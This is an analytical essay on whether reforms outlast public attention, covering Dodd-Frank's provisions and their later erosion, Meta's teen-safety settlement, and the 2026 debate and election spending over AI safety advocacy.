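People who think the techlash succeeded can point to Meta's 2026 settlement. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) called it the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thought Meta settled because damaging evidence was coming out at trial while California considered new legislation. On this reading, the failed bills helped by keeping the subject under discussion, and Congress had also strengthened the states' position in antitrust cases.

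The tobacco comparison supports waiting longer before judging whether attention to technology platforms will produce law. The US Surgeon General's report on smoking came out in 1964, the main state settlement followed in 1998, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes only in 2009. Anyone who had judged the anti-smoking campaign after ten years would have missed most of its results.

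Patience can also excuse anything, because a campaign that has not won yet might always win later. A simple calculation shows how much a few years of failure should count. Suppose a bill is equally likely to be hopeless or viable, and a viable bill has a 20% chance of passing in each two-year Congress. After *n* Congresses without success, the probability that it is hopeless is

**1 ÷ (1 + 0.8ⁿ).**

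That is 61% after two Congresses, 66% after three and 75% after five. KOSA is about to finish its third. The numbers are invented, and the chances in successive Congresses are not independent, but under assumptions like these four years of failure is weak evidence. The advocacy coalition researchers' minimum of ten years is a more sensible period for judging a whole campaign, if its members write down at the start what they want and from which institution.

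Ten years after the 2016 election, the backlash has made more progress on some demands than on others. Congress has not passed disclosure rules for online political advertising, which were the first demand, or a general privacy law, though many states have passed general privacy laws of their own. The campaign against market power has won important rulings against Google and lost the main one against Meta, with appeals still to come. The push for child safety has made the most progress, through a settlement that binds one company but not future ones.

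Even where the campaign won, the delay meant that some teenagers would benefit little. A girl who had just turned 13 when the newspapers published Instagram's research in September 2021 was almost 18 when Meta agreed to the new limits, which will stop applying to her on her next birthday.

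## Making change last: financial regulation after 2008

The campaigns against technology platforms never led Congress to pass a major law, but the 2008 financial crisis did so within two years. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, when unemployment was still above 9%. Public attention then moved on, so the act is a good test of whether a change can outlast the attention that helped bring it about.

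Baumgartner and colleagues, writing on punctuated-equilibrium theory, are fairly optimistic that change will last. They expect lock-in, meaning that new rules, institutions and insiders keep a change in place after attention has fallen. The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission fits this claim well, but financial regulation after 2008 fits it only in part.

### What helps a reform survive

The political scientist Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows six reforms after enactment, all meant to serve the general public at the expense of organized interests. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he said his main conclusion was that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted." Kelman (2008), who had led one of the six reforms, an overhaul of federal purchasing in the 1990s, drew the lesson in *How to sustain reforms* that reforms last best if they change institutions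 or the way policy is made.

Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* turned this work into a set of conditions for lasting reform and applied them to Dodd-Frank in 2013. A reform is more likely to last if it removes the institutions its opponents depend on. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set a date to abolish the agency that had protected them from competition, so airlines that wanted the old system back had no agency to lobby. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but didn't change the procedure for passing tax bills, and the loopholes returned.

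A reform also needs beneficiaries who would notice its loss. The Model Cities program of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same total, and nobody received enough to fight for the program. Reforms are more likely to last if benefits arrive early, as Medicare's did within a year, and if companies reorganize around the new rules. After deregulation, airlines that could not adapt to competition merged or failed, and the survivors had built their businesses around it.

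Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that Congress is more likely to amend a law later if many members originally voted against it. Some of those amendments strengthen the law, however.

Survival in name is a weak test of lock-in. A better test is whether the institution still does the work its founders wanted. Another study they cite put a new spending program's risk of termination at about 1% a year for its first ten years. At that rate, about 90% of programs last ten years (0.99¹⁰), including some that have stopped doing much.

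### The community before the crisis

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. In the 1990s banks traded most of them privately, with little regulation. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a paper in which she asked whether these private contracts needed more oversight. On the same day the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) jointly objected that her questions could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

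That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivative positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 financial firms to rescue it with $3.6 billion. This strongly supported Born's case, but Congress still barred her agency from acting for six months. She left office in 1999, and in December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act as part of a much larger spending bill. The act put most private derivatives beyond the CFTC's reach and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

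Born had a venue with a plausible claim to authority, an expert staff and a focusing event. But she had almost no organized support outside the government, and her opponents could take away the venue's authority. The face value of private derivatives worldwide then rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in mid-2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but the growth shows how much business the 2000 act had left largely unregulated.

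Rules on bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, came from an even smaller group. If a bank has $100 of assets and $4 of capital, a 5% fall in the value of its assets makes it insolvent. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors who meet in Switzerland, sets the international minimums. Its 2004 agreement, Basel II, let the largest banks estimate their risks with their own models, and those estimates helped determine how much capital they had to hold. The Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, had pressed for this. Supervisors had a legitimate reason to agree, because the banks knew far more about their own loans than supervisors did.

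Most members of both circles believed that lenders would police themselves because they stood to lose money if they didn't. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve for 18 years, told Congress that he and others who had relied on lenders' self-interest were in "a state of shocked disbelief".

### Who came in after 2008

By then Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, the insurer AIG had needed an $85 billion government loan because of losses on derivatives, and Congress had approved a $700 billion rescue fund. These events changed the policy image of finance from a technical subject that experts were handling well to a casino whose losses the taxpayer had covered.

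In a 2007 article, Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who studied bankruptcy, proposed an agency to regulate financial products the way the government regulates appliances. She pointed out that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but lenders could sell mortgages with the same chance of costing a family its home. In late 2008 congressional leaders put her on the panel overseeing the rescue fund, and its members made her the chair.

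In 2009 more than 200 consumer, labor and civil rights groups formed Americans for Financial Reform to lobby for new rules. Some of the others who joined the push for regulation had been insiders. Gary Gensler had spent 18 years at Goldman Sachs and, as a Treasury official, had supported the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. As chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission from 2009, he pushed to regulate the derivatives that the act had exempted.

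Dodd-Frank created a consumer bureau much like the one Warren had proposed and a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. It required many derivatives to pass through clearinghouses and included the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investment in hedge funds. The law passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39. Only three Republicans voted for it, although about six in ten Republican voters supported tighter regulation of banks.

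The Dodd-Frank Act abolished only one regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Representative Barney Frank had wanted to merge the SEC and the CFTC. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, he had to give way because the farm lobby's allies in Congress wanted the CFTC to keep overseeing agricultural contracts. Patashnik and Zelizer concluded that the law failed two of their conditions, since it left the industry's base of power intact and gave regulators too little capacity to carry out the duties it assigned them.

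### The Volcker rule goes back to the specialists

Congress left most of the details to agencies. Nearly three years after the law was signed, regulators had written only 38% of the 398 rules it required, according to Common Dreams' *Why Lobbyists Win* (2013), an opinion piece critical of the banks. The delay gave the industry time, and few reporters followed such dull work, so business was back in the quiet politics where it usually does best.

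Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor at Duke, found an unusually good way to see who took part. Agencies rarely have to disclose whom they meet before they propose a rule, but several did so voluntarily for Dodd-Frank. Krawiec, in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, counted contacts about the Volcker rule between July 2010 and October 2011, when regulators published their proposal:

| Participant | Contacts | Share |
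|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 | 78.2% |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 | 7.8% |
| Industry associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 | 7.1% |
| Public-interest, labor and research groups | 19 | 4.2% |
| Others, namely Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staffs | 12 | 2.7% |

The industry accounted for 93.1% of the total. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts, against 31 for everyone outside the industry. Krawiec counted each organization at a meeting as a separate contact, so one meeting between the SEC and four labor unions supplied four of the 19 contacts in the fourth row. Some industry meetings had far more participants. Counting meetings instead might change the ratio, but would probably not close a gap this large. Lloyd Blankfein, who ran Goldman Sachs, also met the SEC's chairman without other bankers present, while the public-interest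 groups nearly always had to share their meetings.

When the new council of regulators asked for advice on the rule, it received about 8,000 letters, nearly all from private citizens. But 7,316 of them, or 91%, were versions of one form letter that Americans for Financial Reform and two allied groups had circulated. Another 515 individuals wrote their own letters, which averaged 86 words, and one consisted only of the word "regulate". The securities industry's trade association submitted a single comment of 19,500 words, nearly half the length of those 515 letters combined.

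The citizens were angry, but Krawiec found that they gave almost no help with the questions regulators had to answer. The law permitted a bank to buy bonds to have them ready for customers or to protect itself against a loss, so regulators had to write a test that separated those purchases from bets. The banks sent detailed drafts and legal arguments about this test, while most of the public asked only for a strong rule.

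Krawiec also found less division within the industry than she had expected. Hedge funds mostly argued against limits on banks' investments in them, even though they might have welcomed the removal of banks as competitors. Large investors, whom the rule's sponsors expected to benefit, hardly took part. The industry also recruited outsiders. Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform* cites a Bloomberg investigation that found some banks had referred clients to consultants and law firms that could help them write letters against the proposal.

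None of this shows how much influence the lobbying had, and Krawiec left open whether it worked, although a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, places her article among studies that find rulemaking biased toward regulated firms. She cites a 2012 study of federal rules by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee, who found that lobbying before a rule was proposed had a measurable effect on the final version when the groups largely agreed. The industry's unity on the Volcker rule therefore probably helped it. Yackee has also found that interest groups have less influence when members of Congress pay attention to a rule, and the two sponsors were still watching the Volcker rule.

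The final rule of December 2013 was tougher on hedging than many banks had hoped. Regulators required banks to tie each hedge to specific risks, in response to JPMorgan's loss of about $6 billion in 2012 on London trades that it had described as a hedge. Reformers also had some expertise by then. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* describes Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests whose members included lawyers and former financial professionals. The group sent regulators a 325-page analysis of the proposal's loopholes. At this stage, a few outsiders who could argue about definitions were probably more useful than several thousand signatures.

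### A consumer bureau that still exists

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was the act's most ambitious attempt to make reform last. Its budget came from the Federal Reserve, so hostile members of Congress could not cut its funding through the annual spending bills. It had a single director, whom the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. Senate Republicans kept Warren from becoming the first director, and she won a Senate seat in 2012 instead. By its own count, the bureau obtained about $21 billion in relief for consumers in its first decade and a half.

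In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and in 2024 it upheld the bureau's funding arrangement. After these rulings, the bureau's design protected it from Congress's budget committees but not from its own leadership. The Trump administration tried to dismiss 88% of the bureau's staff in 2025, according to Banking Dive.

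On December 1, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on what followed, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. It found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau used to start between 8 and 56 cases a year, but has started only one since adopting its new priorities. Almost 40% of its staff retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau's stated reasons were to reduce the regulatory burden and respect the limits of its legal authority.

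Courts have kept the bureau from disappearing. In June, an appeals court stopped the administration from immediately cutting about two-thirds of the bureau's workforce (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In September, a third judge held that the 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). But courts rarely tell an agency which companies to investigate.

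Congress also nearly halved the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts and litigation* (2026) calls this a durable constraint and notes that the bureau's legal powers have not changed. A later director could use those powers again, but with less money and without many of the bureau's experienced staff.

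A commission with several members would once have been harder to turn around than a single director, but it might not have helped here, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies too. The bureau's larger weakness was that few of its beneficiaries would defend it. In December 2024 it issued a rule limiting what large banks could charge for overdrafts. It estimated that the rule would save consumers up to $5 billion a year, or $225 for each household that paid such fees (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026, *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*). That works out to about 22 million households. The rule covered roughly 175 institutions, which stood to lose an average of about $29 million a year each. Losses of that size gave them good reason to lobby hard against the rule, while hardly any households would follow a regulation for the sake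 of $225 they had not yet received.

Congress overturned the overdraft rule by simple majorities, and Trump signed the repeal in May 2025. Because the rule would not have taken effect for another five months, no household lost savings it was already receiving.

State officials have taken over some of the bureau's work. The bureau dropped lawsuits against Capital One and the company behind the payment service Zelle on terms that prevented it from filing the same claims again, and New York's attorney general then brought similar suits. Dodd-Frank had deliberately left room for the states, and enforcement has held up better in New York than in Washington. This second venue does much less for people in states whose attorneys general are not interested in using it.

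Warren and other newcomers can still draw attention to the bureau's decline. Vixio's *Competing Reports on CFPB Downsizing Signal Continued Volatility for Regulated Firms* reports that she led the five senior Democrats who asked for the GAO's reviews. But this kind of scrutiny is getting harder. In August 2026, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, the bureau said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which advocates had used to spot patterns of misconduct.

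### Why derivatives clearing lasted

A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a trade. If one bank owes another $50 million on a derivative and fails, the second bank may lose the money. If they trade through a clearinghouse, the first bank owes the money to the clearinghouse, and the clearinghouse owes it to the second bank. The clearinghouse collects collateral from both and covers the loss if one defaults. Dodd-Frank required many common derivatives to go through clearinghouses, in line with a 2009 agreement among the G20 countries.

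The clearing requirement is still in place. By the late 2010s, clearinghouses handled about three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives outstanding worldwide, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Some of the growth in clearing would have happened without the requirement, since large dealers were already clearing many trades with each other before the crisis. The shift to clearing has also concentrated risk in a few clearinghouses that governments could not easily allow to fail.

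No new agency protected clearing, and Gensler left the CFTC in early 2014. Clearing was best protected by commercial interests. Clearinghouses earn fees on every trade, banks have paid for the systems that connect to them, and foreign regulators impose similar rules, so a bank would gain little by helping to repeal the American requirement. Patashnik and Zelizer saw this kind of adaptation in the airlines.

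A neighboring provision, which required banks to move their riskier derivatives into separately funded affiliates, had none of these protections. In 2013 the *New York Times* found that Citigroup's suggestions accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to weaken it. Congress repealed most of the provision in December 2014 by adding similar language to a spending bill that had to pass to keep the government open. Warren attacked the repeal on the Senate floor and drew a few days of national coverage, but she could not get it removed from the bill. The deadline for banks to complete the change had not yet arrived, so they gave up nothing by reversing it.

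### The 2018 rollback and the dispute over capital

Dodd-Frank applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for most of these rules to $250 billion. The bill passed the Senate 67 to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus voting for it. Its supporters talked mainly about small and regional banks, which have branches in every state and had a much better image than Wall Street.

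When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had $209 billion in assets, which put it between the old threshold and the new one. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the 2018 law, and the way the Federal Reserve carried it out, had weakened supervision. Defenders of the law reply that the bank's main mistake was an ordinary bet on interest rates, which supervisors had noticed and could have stopped under the rules they still had. Both points can be true. Congress did not restore the old threshold even after this focusing event.

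Regulators instead proposed in July 2023 to raise capital requirements at large banks by about 16% overall. This time the industry widened the conflict. Banks ran television advertisements during professional football games, warning that the plan would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive. The campaign worked, and in September 2024 the regulators cut the planned increase to about 9% for the largest banks. They never adopted the smaller increase either.

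Three agencies replaced the plan with new proposals in March 2026, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that welcomed the proposals. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, expected banks' capital burden to fall. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, noted that the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. By June the largest banks were making their final requests to the Federal Reserve about trading, lending and risk requirements, according to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes amid Fed* (2026).

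The Federal Reserve also changed its stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and so affect how much capital it must hold. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the board voted 6 to 1 on September 30 to average results over two years and to invite comments on its scenarios and models annually. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) said this would make the tests more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile. Banks can fairly complain about requirements that jump from year to year for reasons they cannot see. But if Krawiec's counts are any guide, most people who comment on those models in detail will work for banks, so the more open procedure could still give banks more influence.

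### What protected each change

| Change | New venue | New insiders | Industry interest in keeping it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer bureau | Yes, with states as a second one | Yes, but many have left | Weak | Exists but does far less |
| Derivatives clearing | No, new powers for old agencies | For a few years | Strong | In force |
| Separate affiliates for risky derivatives | No | No | None | Mostly repealed in 2014 |
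| Volcker rule | No | A few expert watchdogs | Weak | In force but looser since 2018 |
| Strict rules for banks above $50 billion | No | Few | None | Mostly limited to larger banks in 2018 |
| Higher bank capital | No | Few | Weak | Loosening from a higher level |

Clearing, the change with the strongest industry support, has lasted best, while the change with the most elaborate new institution has lost most of its activity in two years. This counts against the simple version of the claim, that new institutions alone hold a change in place. But clearing may have survived partly because banks disliked it less from the start, in which case their later investment explains less than it seems to. Six changes from one law in one country are also too few to settle the question.

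### Did 2008 break the community or reshuffle it?

People who think the crisis broke the old community can cite several changes. The largest banks' ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets more than doubled between early 2009 and the early 2020s. The CFTC now regulates the derivatives that Congress once barred it from regulating. The consumer movement, which barely had a voice in banking policy before 2008, now has a permanent coalition and an ally on the Senate Banking Committee. To try to defeat the 2023 capital plan, the industry had to buy advertising during football games, which it never needed to do for Basel II.

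The opposite view is that the crisis mostly reshuffled the people already involved in financial policy. The congressional committees and the main bank regulators kept their jurisdiction, whereas in nuclear policy Congress abolished the Joint Committee and split the commission. Patashnik and Zelizer describe the financial reform as placing new institutions on top of old ones instead of dismantling the old ones. The industry supplied 93% of the contacts on the Volcker rule within 15 months after the law passed, while the public was still angry. Gensler came from Goldman Sachs, and however sincere his conversion was, reformers could not count on another like it.

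The reshuffling view seems closer to the truth for bank capital, where the same few agencies and the largest banks still work out the details among themselves. In consumer protection, the old community did break, because people with no earlier part in banking policy gained an agency and used it for over a decade. An administration hostile to the agency then took control of it. Even if many bankers benefit, this is different from bankers quietly regaining their old position. Derivatives fall in between, because the rules changed permanently but the people who write them are still mostly specialists from the industry and two agencies.

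### A checklist for lock-in

- **Remove the old venue if possible.** If an agency or committee that favored the old policy keeps its jurisdiction, opponents will go back to it.
- **Write the important definitions into the law.** Whatever Congress leaves to an agency, the industry can contest again with fewer people watching.
- **Plan for a hostile president as well as a hostile Congress.** Independent funding is of limited use if the agency's own head does not want to spend it.
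- **Give a second venue the power to enforce the rule.** State attorneys general can bring cases that a federal agency drops.
- **Deliver something people will notice early.** Congress can cancel a future benefit more easily than one that people already receive.
- **Make reversal expensive for companies.** A rule is safer once firms have paid to comply, or once some of them profit from it.
- **Fund a few experts for the rulemaking years.** They should be able to draft definitions, attend meetings and compare the proposed rule with the final one.
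- **Record what the institution does each year.** Counts of cases, inspections and staff can reveal a decline while the law on paper stays the same.

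## Whether AI safety advocates have gained from a wider conflict

The 2008 crash brought the public into banking policy whether reformers wanted it or not. AI safety advocates, who want safeguards against the technology's most catastrophic risks, have had more choice about how much public attention to seek. For years most of them preferred the "inside game" of working at labs, advising officials and writing for think tanks. Since about 2023 a growing minority has tried the "outside game" of protests, advertising and elections. The two groups disagree about whether public involvement has helped.

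### The case for bringing in the public

AI safety advocates had some successes working directly with policymakers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

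People who want a wider movement expect more such losses as long as the industry has more money and few voters follow the issue. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates can match the industry's power only by allying with people who care about jobs, children or surveillance. He expects Congress to act on AI and thinks the organized groups that take part will shape what it does.

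Outside pressure can also help the people who negotiate. Some animal welfare groups protest against meat companies while others bargain with them, and the companies have more reason to make concessions if refusing means bad publicity. Similarly, an independent evaluator could more easily get access to an unreleased model if the public expected labs to allow outside tests. Even unpopular protests may help moderates. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but Transformer reports that Social Change Lab credits it with raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes.

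The movement is still small. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and about two hundred people. Warnings about extinction do badly with the general public, so a mass movement would consist mostly of people with other aims. Transformer replies that safety advocates have little to lose by joining a coalition, because extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI. This is true of public attention, but advocates who help draft a bill in private do risk something, since new allies may want different clauses.

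Widening the conflict can also take too long for advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, admires the British abolitionists for combining work in Parliament with popular support, but they needed two decades to end the slave trade and about three more to end slavery.

A wider movement also has less control over its members. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. A single attack is not enough evidence to tell whether organized politics gives angry people a better outlet, as Transformer argues, or spreads the alarm that makes a few of them dangerous.

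### The case for keeping the subject quiet

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that attention makes AI policy volatile. Once voters worry about losing their jobs to AI, they will blame it for unemployment from any cause, and a bill's fate will depend on inflation or the national mood instead of its merits. Politicians will also fit AI into whatever they already campaign on. The advocates who raised the subject cannot control how voters or politicians respond.

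He thinks some policies need public pressure anyway. Congress will not redistribute a lot of money to displaced workers without it, and a policy that is only roughly right would still help them. He thinks rules for frontier models need more precision because clumsy ones could do more harm than good. Strict limits on releasing models, for example, might lead labs to keep their best ones for internal use, where the public would have even less influence over them.

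Attention works much better for stopping a bill than for passing one, since opponents do not have to agree on an alternative. Leicht's example is the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Musicians in Nashville and people who feared human extinction from AI both opposed it, and it made little difference that they wanted different things.

He advises settling frontier safety through negotiation before the public takes an interest. Both sides could use their political money to persuade candidates to talk about something else. On subjects that will become prominent anyway, advocates should have workable proposals ready. For instance, if a politician is likely to demand a special tax on AI, advocates might persuade him or her that higher corporate taxes would be just as popular and work better.

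One objection to Leicht's advice is that companies have no reason to bargain if nobody is watching. Leicht concedes that advocates would be rational to raise the alarm in that case, and he warns the industry that refusing to compromise now will bring worse regulation later. This concession weakens his advice, because a threat of public anger works only if someone could carry it out. The technology industry accepted California's 2018 privacy law largely because it faced a ballot initiative it feared more.

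Some may also object on democratic grounds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them before those decisions are made. Leicht admits that this keeps him up at night. He answers that elected officials are entitled to attempt a solution during their terms, after which voters can judge the record, and he would give them until the next presidential election. This answer works fairly well for a statute, because members of Congress vote on it in public, but poorly for the government's pre-release testing framework, which voters are not allowed to read. It also fits awkwardly with his suggestion about political money, since a politician whom donors have persuaded to drop a subject is not simply using their own judgment.

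*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an online forum, takes a middle position. It accepts that licensing and treaties are political but urges safety advocates to keep quiet about everything else, from housing to the Middle East. It cites climate change as a warning, because the issue became partisan in the United States partly through the fossil fuel industry's efforts and partly because activists took up other causes. One commenter replied that safety advocates had kept too far from the left, and that closer ties might have made them warier of joining commercial labs. The essay's advice is sensible for housing, but it does not settle whether advocates should speak about jobs and data centers, which are plainly part of the argument over AI.

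### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal

Leicht's main example of attention backfiring is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. Safety advocates were partly responsible for the politicians' interest. In February 2026, Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley. The two argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

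Leicht thinks the left would have turned against AI anyway, because the subject fits its case against corporate power so well. He thinks safety advocates only sped this up and added some of their own language. He calls the proposal incoherent, gives it almost no chance of passing, and says even sympathetic people defended it mainly as a way to send a message.

He seems right about the bill's chances, since it had not become law by December and a Republican president could veto it. But he may undervalue its message. A demand that has no chance of being met can make a milder one look moderate, as Insulate Britain's may have done, and by early December Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. However, those proposals also followed the summer's disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6, and nobody has shown that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill helped them.

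### A choice with invented numbers

Suppose advocates must choose between a quiet bargain and an open fight. The bargain has a 60% chance of producing a modest law worth 2 and otherwise produces nothing. The fight has a 25% chance of a strong law worth 8, a 25% chance of a harmful law worth −2, and a 50% chance of nothing. The expected value of each choice is the sum of its outcomes' values multiplied by their probabilities:

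| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet bargain | 0.6 × 2 | 1.2 |
| Open fight | 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × (−2) | 1.5 |
| Open fight, if the bad law is worth −4 | 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × (−4) | 1.0 |

The open fight is better under the initial values, but the bargain is better if the bad law is twice as harmful. The two choices are equal when the bad law is worth −3.2. If the bargain's chance of success is only 40%, its value falls to 0.8, and the fight is better even with the more harmful law. Leicht and McCoy could therefore agree about the goal and still choose differently, because Leicht expects public fights to produce bad laws and McCoy doubts that the industry will bargain.

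The choices also affect each other. If a credible threat of an open fight raised the bargain's chance of success to 80%, the bargain would be worth 1.6, more than any option in the table. That threat requires some advocates to build a public following while others negotiate, and the first group may struggle to get its followers to stop fighting once there is a deal.

The average also doesn't show the one-in-four chance that the fight does harm. That risk would worry anyone who thinks current policy is tolerable. People who think catastrophe is close may accept it because they expect a modest law to achieve almost nothing, and they would value such a law at less than 2.

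### What the AI groups spent in 2026

Two networks spent most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's associated nonprofit. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

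The most widely quoted figure comes from Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but it combines two industries. About $170 million of the $250 million was cryptocurrency money. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted only groups that favor the AI industry. The main totals measure different things:

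| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| White | $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests |
| Gage | $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' spending in federal filings as of November 6 |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The two main networks, in primaries only |
| Rouhandeh | Over $29 million | Pro-industry groups' direct spending by late October, without nonprofits |

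All of these figures leave out some state politics. The Texas Tribune, for instance, found that a committee backed by Meta had spent more than $1.2 million at the state level in Texas. Money raised is a separate measure. By April, Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million but had reported a little over $75 million, according to Transformer.

Gage's figures cast some doubt on the argument that safety advocates need the public because the industry will always outspend them. Groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. But much of the money for regulation came from people connected to Anthropic, an AI company whose interests will not always match those of safety advocates. The figures also cover only election spending, not lobbying.

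### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future made him its main target. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026), an early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation.

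The attacks on Bores may have helped him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode claims that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. By March, a poll for Public First had him at 20%, one point ahead of his rival Micah Lasher, despite $1.95 million in attack ads (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Both claims come from Bores's allies, and candidates often rise in the polls anyway as voters learn their names.

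Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that pro-safety groups eventually spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Stan puts Public First's share of the pro-Bores spending at about $15 million. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, who won in June with 39% of the vote.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores and succeeded, but it gained little. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data centers and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he told both companies' allies that he would not take direction from them. Public First's side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and lost, although Rogelberg notes that Lasher was already the favorite.

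Schattschneider would have expected the industry to keep this conflict small, since it was doing well in private. Instead, its allies spent $8 million on messages to Manhattan voters, and spending that much signaled that AI regulation was important enough to fight over. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

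Leading the Future had copied a method that worked for cryptocurrency companies in 2024, defeating a few critics and frightening the rest. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* points out that few Americans owned cryptocurrency, whereas the AI industry faced fast-growing populist anger. Voters had little reason to resent the cryptocurrency money because the fight was obscure, but by 2026 a candidate could campaign against AI money.

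It is harder to tell whether the spending frightened any politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Some ignored it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop a transparency bill, attacked AI money and won his state senate contest. But a legislator who quietly decided against writing a bill would leave no record, the problem Bachrach and Baratz identified with nondecisions.

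### Winning races and causing wins

Gage reports that Leading the Future, on the industry's side, entered three competitive general-election contests in November and lost all three. The largest was the South Carolina Senate race, where Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports.

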